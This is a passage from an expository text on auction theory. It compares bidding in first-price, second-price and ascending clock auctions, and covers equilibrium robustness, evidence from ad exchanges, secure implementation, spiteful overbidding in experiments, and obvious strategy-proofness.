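Against Bob alone, Ann's equilibrium bid is 0.4. She wins if his value is below 0.8, so her expected profit is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Bids of 0.3 and 0.5 would each give her 0.30.

Against three rivals her equilibrium bid is 0.6, with an expected profit of about 0.10. If she mistakenly thought she had only one rival and bid 0.4, her expected profit would fall to about 0.06.

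Ann may lose nothing by misjudging Bob's plan. Suppose he bids some fraction *c* of his value. A bid *b* no higher than *c* beats him with probability *b*/*c*, so Ann's expected profit is (0.8 − *b*)*b*/*c*. Changing *c* multiplies the expected profit from all such bids by the same factor, so 0.4 remains the best bid as long as *c* is at least 0.4.

| Bob bids | Ann's best bid | Her expected profit from it | Her expected profit from 0.4 |
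|---|---|---|---|
| his full value | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| half his value | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| a quarter of his value | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

If Bob bids his full value, Ann's expected profit from bidding 0.4 halves, but no other bid would earn her more. If he bids a quarter of his value, his bid never exceeds 0.25, so Ann can win by bidding 0.25. She pays 0.15 more than she needs to if she bids 0.4.

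This tolerance depends on the uniform distribution. Suppose Bob still bids half his value, but his value is the higher of two uniform draws. Ann's best bid is then 0.5, which always wins and gives her 0.30, while a bid of 0.4 gives her 0.256 on average.

### What Ann has to believe

To derive 0.4 as her equilibrium bid, Ann must believe that she has one rival, that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely for him, that he is risk-neutral, and that he follows the equilibrium plan. Attitudes to risk matter because a risk-averse bidder will accept a smaller profit for a better chance of winning, and so bids higher. If Ann and Bob both valued a profit at its square root, they would each bid two thirds of their value in equilibrium instead of half.

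Bidders use these beliefs only to predict their rivals' bids. Vickrey remarked that a bidder is directly concerned only with the probability distribution of the others' bids. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2025), in *Prior-Independent Bidding Strategies for First-Price Auctions*, narrow this to the distribution of the highest competing bid.

Assuming that everyone is rational helps Ann only a little with that prediction. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2003), in *Rationalizable bidding in first price auctions*, asked which bids remain possible if the bidders' rationality is common knowledge but their beliefs about each other's bids may be wrong. They found that every positive bid below the equilibrium bid remains possible, as do some bids above it. Ann may bid very little because she thinks Bob will, and she may think that because she believes he expects a very low bid from her. Rationality does impose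 an upper limit on bids, which is well below a bidder's value when that value is high but close to it when the value is low.

The calculation also becomes harder when the bidders draw their values from different distributions. Vickrey found the general problem mathematically intractable, and showed that the painting may go to the person who values it less. He did solve a case in which Ann knows Bob's value exactly. Bob then has to randomize his bid, because if he always bid the same amount, Ann would bid just above it whenever she valued the painting at more than that.

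Even if all her beliefs are correct, Ann may wish she had bid differently once she learns Bob's value. If it is 0.5 and he follows the equilibrium plan, he bids 0.25, so her bid of 0.4 was higher than she needed to win. In an *ex post equilibrium*, each player's plan remains a best response whatever the others' values turn out to be, as long as the others follow their plans. Kasberger (2022) points out in *An Equilibrium Model of the First-Price Auction with Strategic Uncertainty* that the first-price auction has no such equilibrium.

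### Wilson's criticism and the reply from experience

The rules of an auction can be common knowledge, because the seller announces them. The economist Robert Wilson argued in 1987 that game theorists assume common knowledge of far more, including the probabilities one person assigns to another's preferences. In a passage quoted in Bergemann and Morris's *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (2012), he wrote: "Only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions will the theory approximate reality."

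Revenue equivalence can fail when these assumptions change slightly. Bergemann and Morris describe a model by Hanming Fang and Morris in which each bidder knows her own value and receives a rough indication of her rival's. In this model, neither the first-price nor the second-price auction consistently raises more revenue.

People who advise bidders have similar complaints. In *Robust Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, Kasberger and Schlag (2022) surveyed 27 academic economists and professional consultants about bidding in these auctions. The vast majority said that working out opponents' values, beliefs and bidding behavior was a serious or substantial problem. About 70% found auction theory useful as qualitative guidance, for example to bid below one's value, but about 20% thought it "fairly useless". Only one respondent suggested calculating an equilibrium.

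Five others suggested estimating the distribution of rivals' bids from past auctions. This is the main defense of the equilibrium approach, because bidders don't have to deduce their beliefs if they can learn them. Vickrey had already proposed that a bidder might learn how the others bid by watching many plays. If Ann has seen enough similar auctions, she can count how often each bid would have won and choose her bid accordingly, without any opinion about anyone's values or rationality. If everyone does this and bidding settles down, they are in the kind of steady state that Osborne had in mind.

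But bidders in some auctions have few useful past bids to learn from. A company usually comes up for sale once, and governments sell radio spectrum so rarely that the market has often changed by the next sale. Sellers may also keep losing bids secret. One of the five survey respondents who recommended using past bids had never had such data when bidding.

Bidders do not always move towards equilibrium as they gain experience. Kagel and Levin (2008), in *Auctions*, describe an experiment by Tibor Neugebauer and Reinhard Selten in which people bid 100 times against computerized rivals. In the first auction, 22% of the participants bid above the risk-neutral equilibrium. Over all 100 auctions, the figure was 75% among those who learned the highest rival bid only after losing, 48% among those who learned it every time, and 41% among those who never learned it. People who see the highest rival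 bid only after losing can find out that they bid too little, but not that they bid too much.

Overbidding is common in the laboratory, even though experimenters usually announce the number of bidders and the distribution of their values. Kagel and Levin report that early explanations focused on risk aversion, but later results cast doubt on it. In one experiment, the people who appeared most risk-averse in their bidding tended to appear least risk-averse on a separate measure. In another, by Robert Dorsey and Laura Razzolini, people with high values bid more in an auction than in a lottery with equivalent odds, but the difference disappeared when the experimenters told them their chances of winning the auction. At least some overbidding therefore seems to come from miscalculating the chances of winning, which a bidder can do even with all the beliefs that the equilibrium requires.

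### Bidding with a weaker prediction

Other economists have taken up Wilson's challenge by asking how to bid with less information. In Gretschko and Mass (2024), *Worst-Case Equilibria in First-Price Auctions*, bidders know only the mean of their rivals' values. In Kasberger's model, bidders know only how many bidders there are, that everyone bids independently, the average winning bid, and the lowest and highest bids that rivals might make. His model predicted bids for Californian highway contracts at least as well as Bayesian Nash equilibrium did.

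Kumar and Mouchtaki assume nothing about the competition. They measure a plan by its *regret*, the difference between its expected profit and the most a bidder could expect if she knew the distribution of the highest rival bid. They look for the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Suppose Ann's own value varies uniformly between 0 and 1 from one auction to the next, and she always bids a fraction *a* of it. One bad case for her is that the others bid nothing. She then overpays by about *a*/2 on average, because a bid near zero would have won. The other bad case is that the highest rival bid is always *a*. She then almost never wins and misses an average profit of (1 − *a*)²/2. The two losses are equal, at about 0.19, when *a* is about 0.38. If she bid half her value, she could lose as much as 0.25 on average.

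With a value of 0.8, Ann would then bid about 0.31 however many rivals she had. That would be a poor bid against three rivals who follow the equilibrium plan. The guarantee limits her worst loss, but she would do better with a good prediction. Kumar and Mouchtaki also construct a more complicated plan that lowers the worst regret further.

Bidders may not need to predict much about their rivals' bids to do well, though. Kasberger and Schlag designed a rule that assumes only some variation and independence in those bids. They tested it on data from a laboratory experiment and timber auctions, measuring how far each bid's profit fell short of the highest available against the actual bids. Bids that followed the rule fell short by 3.1% in the laboratory and 1% in the timber auctions. Equilibrium bids, where these could be calculated, fell short by 4.2% and 1.2%. The real bids fell short by 10.5%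 and 6.6%, though the timber bidders' values had to be estimated from other auctions.

### The advertising exchanges

When someone opens a web page, an exchange may auction each advertising space on it within milliseconds. Advertisers bid for each impression, a single display of an ad, through firms called demand-side platforms. Exchanges traditionally used second-price auctions, but publishers, who own the websites, saw that the highest bid was often far above the second-highest. They began to set price floors to capture some of the difference, and advertisers came to suspect that some of the floors were set after the bids arrived. A first-price auction removes that worry because the winner pays her own bid.

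Several ad exchanges began switching to first-price auctions in 2017. Google was the last major exchange to do so, according to AdExchanger's *Google Switches To First-Price Auction*. It announced the change in March 2019, and by December all traffic on its exchange used first-price auctions, according to its release notes (Google, 2019).

In a second-price auction, an advertiser has to estimate what an impression is worth to her, and in a first-price auction she also has to estimate her chance of winning at each possible bid. *Double Distributionally Robust Bid Shading for First Price Auctions* (2024) explains that she should be more cautious and bid less if she is unsure of the value, but that she can do better by bidding more if she is unsure of the competition.

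Google helped bidders predict their rivals' bids. In *An update on first price auctions for Google Ad Manager*, Bigler (2019) announced that the company planned to require all its partners to share and receive bid data, which some had previously declined to do. *Rolling out first price auctions to Google Ad Manager partners* (Bigler, 2019) later confirmed that buyers would learn the lowest bid that would have won after each auction. Unless a price floor sets it, this is the highest competing bid, which is all a bidder needs to predict about her rivals. The largest demand-side platforms were meanwhile building algorithms for *bid shading*, or bidding below value. In Digiday's *‘It’s going to be a big change for us’*, the consultant Wayne Blodwell predicted that publishers would see prices spike and then fall back.

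Goke, Weintraub and colleagues found roughly this pattern on another exchange, Xandr, in *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (2021, revised July 2026). They studied four groups of publishers that switched at different times, and compared their average impression prices with those of publishers that had not yet switched. A second analysis gave more weight to comparison publishers whose earlier prices had followed a similar path. The table gives the initial price increases from both analyses.

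| Switch | First analysis | Second analysis | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017, 160 publishers | 73% | 43% | prices mostly stayed higher |
| September 2019, 44 publishers | 34% | 25% | the increase faded in about 60 to 70 days |
| April 2020, 15 publishers | 41% | 25% | it faded in about 30 days in the first analysis, but returned for a time, and in 15 weeks in the second |
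| June 2020, one publisher | 63% | no clear increase | it faded in about 30 days in the first analysis |

If all the bidders had gone straight to the new equilibrium, prices would have moved once and stayed there. Goke and colleagues conclude that some bidders shaded too little at first and gradually learned to shade more. They inferred this from prices because they did not have individual bids for these comparisons. In some versions of the analysis, though, prices rose again ten weeks after the September 2019 switch, and they have no clear explanation.

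Higher prices did not always raise revenue. In the month after the 2017 switch, the publishers' average daily revenue rose from about $149,000 to $216,000. After the September 2019 switch, it fell from about $14,000 to under $10,000 because they sold over 40% fewer impressions. Bigler reported that Google's tests showed a neutral to positive effect on publishers' total revenue, but he gave no figures.

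Bidders also differed in how quickly they adapted. After the 2017 switch, advertisers who used Xandr's own bidding algorithm paid 39% more per impression at first, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after six days. The other bidders initially paid 84% more, and their increase lasted for at least 60 days. Users of Xandr's algorithm also had the smaller initial increase in two of the other three switches. The exception was April 2020, when they cut their purchases by 80% and may have kept buying only the impressions they valued most.

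Goke and colleagues also cite a study by Alcobendas and Zeithammer, who did have data on individual bids, from a publisher that switched in early 2019. Three months after the switch, advertisers still shaded their bids too little on about half of the ads in the study.

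## The second-price auction: a best bid that needs no prediction

In a second-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Vickrey proposed the rule as a sealed-bid counterpart to the ordinary auction with rising bids. Bidding in an ordinary auction stops at about the second-highest value, because only one bidder is then willing to continue. The object therefore goes to whoever values it most, which a first-price auction does not guarantee when the bidders differ.

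Vickrey thought the rule would also save bidders the work of predicting each other's bids. He wrote that this "general market appraisal" becomes "entirely superfluous", because each bidder only has to work out what the object is worth to her. He expected this to attract more bidders, which would tend to raise the price.

The same paper applies the idea to a public agency that buys a commodity from several sellers. If the agency sets a single price based on the sellers' reports, a seller can push the price up by understating how much she is willing to supply. Vickrey proposed that the agency instead pay her, for each unit, the price that would have balanced supply and demand if she had stopped at that unit. Her report then determines how much she sells, but it can't raise the payment for any particular unit. Vickrey doubted that anyone would adopt this scheme, because the agency would pay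 out more than it took in, a problem that doesn't arise when auctioning a single painting.

Bidders do have to trust the seller. If he can add a false bid just below the highest one, the winner in effect pays her own bid, and she should bid as she would in a first-price auction. Advertisers had a similar suspicion about price floors on the ad exchanges. Vickrey suggested that a trustworthy third party collect the bids and that the winner see the bid that set her price. He also assumed that the bidders do not collude.

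### Why truthful bidding is weakly dominant

Amounts are now in hundreds of dollars, and the painting is worth 8 to Ann. The table shows her profit from three possible bids, depending on her rivals' highest bid.

| Highest rival bid | Ann bids 6 | Ann bids 8 | Ann bids 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she bids 6, she misses a profitable purchase when the highest rival bid is 7. If she bids 10, she overpays when the highest rival bid is 9. In the other two rows, all three bids give the same result.

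Let *v* be Ann's value and *m* the highest rival bid. *Bidding in Second-Price Auctions*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives a general proof by considering two cases. If she would win by bidding *v*, then *m* is at most *v* and she gains *v* − *m*. A higher bid still wins at the same price. A lower bid either wins at the same price or loses, and losing gives her nothing. If she would lose by bidding *v*, then *m* is at least *v*. A lower bid also loses, and a higher bid either loses or wins at a price of *m*, which is at least what the painting is worth to her. So no bid does better than *v*, and any other bid *b* does worse when *m* is between *b* and *v*. Bidding *v* is therefore weakly dominant.

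The proof works because Ann's bid decides only whether she wins, while her rivals' bids set the price. It compares profits case by case without averaging them, so the result doesn't depend on Ann's attitude to risk, the number of rivals or the likelihood of each of their bids. She will have no reason to regret a truthful bid after seeing all the others. But the argument holds only for private values.

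If the winner paid the third-highest bid, Ann's best bid would depend on what the others bid. Suppose her two rivals bid 9 and 5. A bid of 8, her value, would lose, but a bid of 10 would win at a price of 5 and make her 3. If the rivals bid 9.5 and 9, a bid of 10 would win at a price of 9 and lose her 1. Vickrey pointed out that under this rule bidders would want to bid somewhat above their values, by an amount that would depend on the others' strategies.

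### Equilibria in which the wrong bidder wins

Suppose the painting is worth 5 to Bob, who is Ann's only rival. If both bid truthfully, Ann wins and pays 5.

Suppose instead that Ann bids 0 and Bob bids 10. Bob wins, pays nothing and makes 5, the most he could make. To outbid him, Ann would have to pay 10 for a painting worth 8 to her, so she cannot gain by changing her bid either. These bids are also a Nash equilibrium, although the painting goes to the person who values it less and the seller receives nothing.

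The auction has many other equilibria. Leaving ties aside, a pair of bids is an equilibrium in two cases. In the first, Ann bids at least 5, Bob bids at most 8, and Ann wins with the higher bid. In the second, Bob bids at least 8, Ann bids at most 5, and Bob wins. *Secure implementation* (Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato, 2007) shows the first case as a "good" area and the second as a "bad" area on a graph of the two bids. In the good area alone, the price can be anything from 0 to 8.

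Bob's bid of 10 is risky because he would lose 3 if Ann bid her value. He can justify it only if he is confident that she will bid low. Ann can justify bidding 0 only if she is certain that he will bid at least 8. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that he will bid 5, bidding 8 earns her 0.03 on average, while bidding 0 earns her nothing.

If she is certain of his bid, she is indifferent among many bids of her own. If she is sure he will bid 5, any bid above 5 gives her a profit of 3, whether it is 6 or 60. If she is sure he will bid 10, any bid below 10 gives her nothing. Every possible bid is a best response to some belief, because any positive bid is best against a rival who is sure to bid 0, and a bid of 0 is best against one who is sure to bid 10. The same is true of Bob, so even common knowledge that both are rational rules out no bids.

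### Cautious beliefs

To rule out these other bids, we need an assumption about beliefs. A cautious conjecture, as before, gives every combination of the others' choices positive probability. In a finite game, a strategy is weakly dominant exactly when it is the unique best response to every cautious conjecture.

Suppose first that *s* is weakly dominant, and compare it with any alternative *s′* under a cautious conjecture that gives each combination *t* the probability μ(*t*). The difference in expected payoff is

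Σ μ(*t*) [*u*(*s*, *t*) − *u*(*s′*, *t*)],

where the sum runs over every *t*. No term is negative, because *s* is never worse. At least one term is positive, because *s* is sometimes better and μ leaves nothing out. So *s* has a strictly higher expected payoff than *s′*.

For the converse, suppose that *s* is the unique best response to every cautious conjecture, but that some other strategy *s′* does better against a particular combination *t\**. Take a conjecture that gives *t\** probability 1 − ε and spreads the remaining ε evenly over everything else. This conjecture is cautious, and when ε is small enough, expected payoffs depend almost entirely on *t\**, so *s′* has the higher expected payoff. That contradicts the assumption, so *s* does at least as well as any other strategy *s′* against every *t*. If the two did equally well against every *t*, *s′* would also be a best response,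 and *s* would not be unique. So *s* does better than *s′* against at least one *t*, which makes *s* weakly dominant.

The theorem covers auctions in which bids must be whole numbers below some limit. Suppose bids run from 0 to 20, in units of $100, and a coin toss decides ties. Ann values the item at 8. She is 99% sure that Bob will bid 10, and she divides the remaining 1% equally among the other 20 bids. Bidding 8 then earns her $1.80 on average, and bidding 0 earns her $0.20. Truthful bidding is better, but by so little that she might not notice.

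Whether truthful bidding is the only rational choice depends on whether rationality includes caution. The definition used so far lets a rational player believe anything, so it does not require caution. *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility* (2023) also treats rationality and caution as separate conditions, and a player who satisfies both never uses a weakly dominated strategy. *K-Implementation* (2011) treats playing an undominated strategy as rational under any reasonable definition. By that standard Ann's truthful bid is rational, but this doesn't show that bidding 0 is irrational.

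Caution is attractive because people make mistakes, and a truthful bid protects Ann against them without lowering her payoff if her prediction is right. But if she has seen the 10 in Bob's sealed envelope, she has good reason to be certain of his bid, and it is hard to say why bidding 0 would be a mistake.

Caution can also conflict with Nash equilibrium, in which players' beliefs are supposed to be correct. If Bob always bids 10, the correct conjecture gives that bid a probability of one, so it isn't cautious. *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility* avoids the conflict by using a ranked list of conjectures. Ann compares bids by the first conjecture on her list and uses the next only to break a tie. Her list is cautious if each of Bob's possible bids has positive probability somewhere on it. She can then be certain in her first conjecture that Bob will bid 10 and still prefer bidding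 8 to bidding 0.

A truthful bid is a best response for Ann whether or not she is cautious, so none of this affects what she should do. It does matter to people who want to predict her bid, including the seller who chose the auction.

### Rules without bad equilibria

A seller can't make bidders cautious, but the designer of a rule can look for one with no bad equilibria. Saijo and colleagues call this *secure implementation*. It requires that truthful reporting be a dominant strategy for everyone (strategy-proofness) and that every Nash equilibrium give the same outcome as truthful reports. Part of the motivation is that people may find a best response more easily than a dominant strategy. If Ann bids truthfully and Bob merely finds a best response to her bid, they are at a Nash equilibrium, and the designer wants it to give the intended outcome.

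They prove that a rule meets this standard exactly when it is strategy-proof and has what they call the *rectangular property*. A rule has this property if, whenever each person would do equally well by switching to the truth while the others kept their reports, the outcome is the same as if everyone had told the truth. The property is necessary because, under a strategy-proof rule, a lie that does as well as the truth is also a best response, so a list of such lies is a Nash equilibrium.

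The second-price auction fails this test. Suppose a painting is worth 8 to Ann and 5 to Bob, but Ann bids 0 and Bob bids 10. Bob wins, pays 0 and gains 5, and he would gain the same amount by bidding 5. Ann gains nothing, and she would still gain nothing by bidding 8. Neither loses anything by lying, but the painting goes to Bob even though Ann values it more.

The auction also fails a weaker requirement called *non-bossiness*, under which nobody can change the outcome without changing her own payoff. If Ann bids 8, Bob can raise his bid from 5 to 7 and make her pay 2 more without changing his own payoff.

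Median voting is non-bossy, but it isn't secure either. If three or more people all name the same wrong number, no one can move the median alone. People have single-peaked preferences when they like outcomes less the further those outcomes are from their favorite, on either side. Saijo and colleagues show that when such people vote without side payments, any secure rule that always picks a single outcome has a dictator, a person who always gets her favorite among the outcomes the rule can produce.

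Secure rules exist for some problems when payments are allowed. Suppose Ann and Bob share a heating system. Ann wants 20 degrees and Bob wants 16, and each person's discomfort is the square of the distance between the actual temperature and their favorite. They report their favorites, the system runs at the average, and each pays a fee equal to the other's discomfort, calculated from the other's report. If both are truthful, the temperature is 18, and Ann's discomfort and fee are both 4. If she says 22 to get 19 degrees, her discomfort falls to 1 but her fee rises to 9, so her total loss rises from 8 to 10.

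Whatever Bob reports, Ann's total loss is lowest when the temperature is halfway between his report and her true favorite. Reporting truthfully gives her that temperature, and any other report is strictly worse. The same holds for Bob, so truthful reporting is the only Nash equilibrium. Earlier, a voter could exploit the mean if she knew what the others had named, but the fee removes her reason to find out. Neither neighbor's fee can be paid to the other, because the one receiving it would then have a reason to misreport.

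This solution depends on being able to adjust the temperature by small amounts. Saijo and colleagues prove that for a yes-or-no decision on a project that could be worth any positive or negative amount to each person, no secure rule always picks the option with the greater total value. A rule that lets anyone veto the project is secure, but it allows one person with a small objection to block a project that everyone else values highly.

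The standard strategy-proof rule for yes-or-no decisions is the *pivotal mechanism*. Everyone reports what the project is worth to them, and it goes ahead if the total is positive. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays what the change costs the others. Suppose a project is worth 3 to Ann and 2 to Bob, but both report −10, so it fails. If Ann alone reported the truth, the total would be −7 and the project would still fail. To save it, she would have to report more than 10 and pay a fee of 10 for something worth 3 to her. The same reasoning applies to Bob, so their reports form a Nash equilibrium that rejects a project they both want.

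Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2006), in *Secure implementation experiments*, tested whether such equilibria matter in practice. They compared the pivotal mechanism with a fee rule for single-peaked preferences, like the one for the heating. To avoid confusion about the rules, they gave pairs of participants payoff tables without explaining the mechanisms behind them. Truthful reporting was dominant under both mechanisms, but participants chose their dominant strategies clearly more often under the fee rule, which has only one equilibrium.

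The bad equilibria may not be the only cause of the difference. With the heating, every lie lowers a participant's payoff, so if she experiments she finds out that lying is a mistake. In the pivotal mechanism, many lies have no effect on her payoff, so she can keep telling them.

### Bidding with rivals' values revealed

Telling bidders their rivals' values should change their bids in a first-price auction, but not in a second-price auction if they follow their dominant strategy. *Asymmetric information about rivals' types in standard auctions* (Andreoni, Che and Kim, 2007) tested both predictions with 80 economics undergraduates, half in each type of auction.

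Each session had 20 participants and 30 rounds. In every round, the computer sorted them into new groups of four and gave each participant a value between 0 and 100 tokens, with every whole number equally likely. Each token was worth 8 cents. Each group then held three auctions with the same values. In the first, bidders knew only their own value. In the second, the computer split the group into pairs and told each bidder the other's value. In the third, everyone saw all four values. Participants learned the results only after all three auctions, so they couldn't infer anything about their rivals from earlier bids. Only the information changed between the auctions, so Andreoni and colleagues could isolate its effect.

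In a first-price auction with four bidders, as we saw earlier, a bidder who knows only her own value should bid three quarters of it in equilibrium. Suppose she learns her partner's value, which is lower than hers. She can be sure of beating him by bidding his value, or a token more, so she only has to predict the other two bidders. She should therefore bid either two thirds of her value, as if there were three bidders, or her partner's value, whichever is higher. If she knows all the values and hers is the highest, she should match the second-highest.

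If her value is 80, for example, she should bid 60 in the first auction. She should lower her bid to about 53 if her partner's value turns out to be 30, and raise it to 70 if her partner's value is 70.

The bids came close to these predictions. In the first auction, bidders with the higher value in their pair bid about 79% of their value, compared with a predicted 75%. In the second, they bid about 70% of their value, compared with a predicted 67%, when their partner's value was too low to matter. Otherwise, their bids matched their partner's value almost exactly on average. In the third auction, 61% of the bidders with the highest value bid the second-highest value or one token more.

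Individual adjustments were less regular. When bidders learned that their first bid had been comfortably above their partner's value, 63% lowered it. When they learned that it had been too low, 54% raised it to match.

Andreoni and colleagues attribute the small amount of overbidding to risk aversion, because the overbidding appeared in the part of the bid that depends on uncertainty about rivals. Miscalculating the chances of winning would produce the same pattern. Kagel and Levin cite an experiment by Armantier and Treich that found biased beliefs about those chances to be the main cause of overbidding.

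Under the second-price rule, the bidders who had the most to gain from winning also behaved much as predicted. In the second auction, those with the higher value in their pair raised their bids by less than 0.01 tokens on average for each extra token of their partner's value. In the third, the bidder with the highest value raised their bid by about 0.09 tokens for each extra token of the second-highest value, an effect not statistically distinguishable from zero. But other bidders did respond to others' values, and truthful bidding became less common as participants learned more.

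| Second-price auctions | Own value only | One rival's value | All values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful bids | 77.3% | 66.4% | 58.4% |
| Bids above value | 14.5% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Bids below value | 8.8% | 11.9% | 16.5% |
| Average price, in tokens | 56.3 | 58.6 | 60.7 |
| Highest-value bidder did not win | 9.6% | 11.9% | 14.5% |

The highest-value bidder still won more often in the second-price auctions than in the first-price ones, where that bidder lost 17% to 22% of the time.

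People strayed further from the dominant strategy as they learned more. A bidder who knows nothing about her rivals can't rule out a rival bid between her value and any other amount she might bid, so any bid other than her value could leave her worse off. Once she knows their values and expects roughly truthful bids, she can see that many other bids would do just as well as bidding her value, so she has less reason to be cautious.

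Velez and Brown (2019, revised November 2026), in *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium*, turn this into a theory of which equilibria to take seriously. They keep only equilibria that people could come close to while choosing strategies with higher expected payoffs more often. Telling the truth is a dominant strategy, so no other strategy earns more, and each player must tell the truth at least some of the time. A player can then also lie in such an equilibrium only if the lie earns as much as the truth against every combination of rivals' preferences that the player thinks possible.

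This excludes the equilibrium in which Ann bids 0 and Bob bids 10, because if Ann sometimes bids 8, Bob sometimes wins at a loss. It also excludes the bad equilibria of median voting, so Velez and Brown consider that rule reliable even though it isn't secure. But if Bob knows that the painting is worth 8 to Ann and that she never bids below 7, he can bid 4 or 6 instead of 5 without losing anything. Ann still wins, but she pays 4 or 6 instead of 5. This problem also disappears when bidders think every combination of values is possible.

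### Spite

Velez and Brown's theory identifies which untruthful bids don't lower a bidder's payoff, but it doesn't explain why anyone would choose one over a truthful bid. Andreoni and colleagues suspected that the motive was spite. A losing bidder in a second-price auction can make the winner pay more if his bid is the second-highest, whereas a losing bid in a first-price auction doesn't affect the price.

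The overbidding came largely from likely losers. When bidders knew only their own values, about 14% of those with the lower value in their pair bid more than that value. When the same people, with the same values, learned that their partner's value was higher, 32% did. In the third auction, the bidder with the second-highest value bid about 0.2 tokens more for each extra token the object was worth to the likely winner. The two bidders with lower values, who were unlikely to affect the price, showed no clear response.

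The overbids also clustered just below the likely winner's value. Of the overbids by people who knew that a rival had a higher value, 19% were exactly one token below that value and another 17% were two to five tokens below. Only 10% were above it, so few of these people can have overbid for the pleasure of winning. One participant overbid in 70% of rounds when in this position, and 94% of those overbids were one token below the rival's value. In a questionnaire afterwards, 24 of the 40 participants said they had bid above their value. Half of those 24 said they had done so to reduce the winner's earnings, although the question had not suggested any reasons.

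This kind of spite cost little, because a loser who bids one token below the winner's value pays nothing if the winner bids truthfully. But about 15% of the highest-value bidders bid below their value in the third auction, so the overbidders ran some risk of winning at a loss. We can't tell from the experiment how much they would have paid to hurt a rival.

The dominance proof fails for a spiteful bidder because it assumes that a losing bidder doesn't care what the winner pays. Suppose Ann's value is 8 and Bob's is 5, and Bob dislikes Ann's profit one fifth as much as he likes his own. If she bids 8 and he bids 5, she makes 3, which he counts as a loss of 0.6. If he bids 7 instead, she makes only 1 and his loss is 0.2, so he prefers 7 to his true value. But if she bids 6, he loses 1 by bidding 7 and winning, and only 0.6 by bidding 5. No bid is best in both cases, so he no longer has a dominant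 strategy and must predict Ann's bid. He also has to know her value to work out his own payoff when he loses, so this is no longer a case of private values.

If Ann cares only about her own profit, bidding 8 is still weakly dominant for her, however spiteful Bob is. Andreoni and colleagues note that she could retaliate by bidding between 5 and 8, so that he might win at a loss. But if he bids 7 and she bids 6, she gives up a profit of 1 to punish him, which makes sense only if she is spiteful too.

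As in the games that Brunner and colleagues studied, money payoffs may not capture everything the participants care about, so an overbid may be a mistake or a sensible choice by someone whose payoffs differ from the model's. Bids below one's value are harder to explain by spite. A low losing bid can only help the winner, and a likely winner who wants to punish an overbidder needs some idea of the overbidder's value to do it safely. When bidders knew only their own values, about 9% of bids were too low across all rounds, compared with under 3% in the last ten. Andreoni and colleagues take the decline as a sign that many of the low bids were mistakes, so some participants evidently took time to learn to bid well even though they already had all the information they needed.

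## The ascending clock auction: recognizing that no prediction is needed

In an ascending clock auction, the price starts low and rises in small steps. At each price, every remaining bidder decides whether to stay in or leave for good. When only one bidder remains, she wins and pays the price at which her last rival dropped out.

The painting is again worth 8 to Ann, in hundreds of dollars. If she plans to stay until the price reaches 8 and then leave, she wins when all her rivals leave earlier, and she pays the price at which the last of them left. She would get the same result from a sealed bid of 8 in a second-price auction. Planning to leave at any other price is likewise equivalent to a sealed bid of that amount. So if everyone stays until the price reaches their value, the winner and the price are the same as when everyone bids truthfully in a second-price auction. Bidders who can see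 their rivals leave have extra options, such as leaving when Bob does, but under private values none is better for Ann than leaving at 8.

People nevertheless behave differently in the two auctions. In 1987, Kagel, Harstad and Levin reported that experimental participants tended to bid above their values in sealed-bid auctions but to drop out close to their values in clock auctions. They wrote that with sealed bids it is "far from obvious" that the only extra wins from bidding slightly above one's value are unwanted ones. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) quotes this remark and defines "obvious" precisely.

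The participants had a dominant strategy but did not recognize it. A bidder who doesn't know that she can ignore her rivals' bids may still try to predict them. Telling her that she can ignore them may not be enough. Li notes that bidders might reasonably doubt such announcements, since Google's advertising for one of its auctions appeared to imply that the auction was strategy-proof when it was not.

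### Obvious dominance

To test whether a strategy *s* is **obviously dominant**, we compare it with each alternative *s′* at the earliest points in the game where the two call for different actions. At every such point, the worst result that *s* can still lead to must be at least as good as the best result that *s′* can still lead to:

min *u*(*s*, *t*) ≥ max *u*(*s′*, *t*),

where *t* on each side runs over everything the others might do, given that play has reached that point. Weak dominance compares *s* and *s′* against the same *t*. Here the worst case for *s* and the best case for *s′* may involve different choices by the others, so the condition is harder to meet. A rule is obviously strategy-proof if everyone has an obviously dominant strategy, whatever their preferences.

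Suppose the clock stands at 5. If Ann leaves, she gets 0. If she stays and plans to leave at 8, she can't do worse than that, because the worst outcome is that a rival outlasts her and she gets 0. Once the price reaches 8, leaving still gives her 0, and staying can't earn her more, because she could only win at a price of 8 or higher. The same reasoning works at every other price, so her strategy is obviously dominant.

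With sealed bids, the best result of bidding 9 is to win for nothing and make 8, while the worst result of bidding 8 is to lose and make 0, so truthful bidding is not obviously dominant. A bid of 8 would also win for nothing if all Ann's rivals bid 0, but to see this she has to hold their bids fixed and compare her own, as the proof of weak dominance did. Economists call this case-by-case comparison *contingent reasoning*.

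Li proves that obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that a person could recognize as weakly dominant without contingent reasoning. Such a person knows the possible results of each of her strategies, but not which choices by the others lead to which result. She can't tell a second-price auction from one in which the winner pays the third-highest bid, because in both a bid of 9 either loses or wins at a price of at most 9. Bidding above one's value can be better than bidding one's value under the third-price rule, so she can't rule out that the same is true under the second-price rule.

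Bidders also need to trust the seller less in a clock auction. Li shows that a rule has an obviously strategy-proof version exactly when someone could run it using only promises that each participant can check against what she observes. In a clock auction, Ann should stay until 8 even if the seller has invented her rivals. The deception may cost her money, but she would do no better by leaving at a different price.

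For a single object, every obviously strategy-proof rule is essentially a clock auction, though prices may differ between bidders. For some other problems, no such rule exists. Suppose Ann, Bob and Matt each own a house, and each prefers both of the other houses to their own. Under *top trading cycles*, everyone points to their favorite house, the owners make whatever swaps this allows, and those who are left repeat the process. Pointing truthfully is a dominant strategy. But suppose Ann answers first, and she likes Bob's house best and Matt's second. If she points to Bob's, Bob and Matt may swap with each other and leave her with her own. If she points to Matt's, he may point to hers, and she gets his. The best result of lying is better than the worst result of telling the truth, and whoever answers first has the same problem.

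### Sealed bids against a clock

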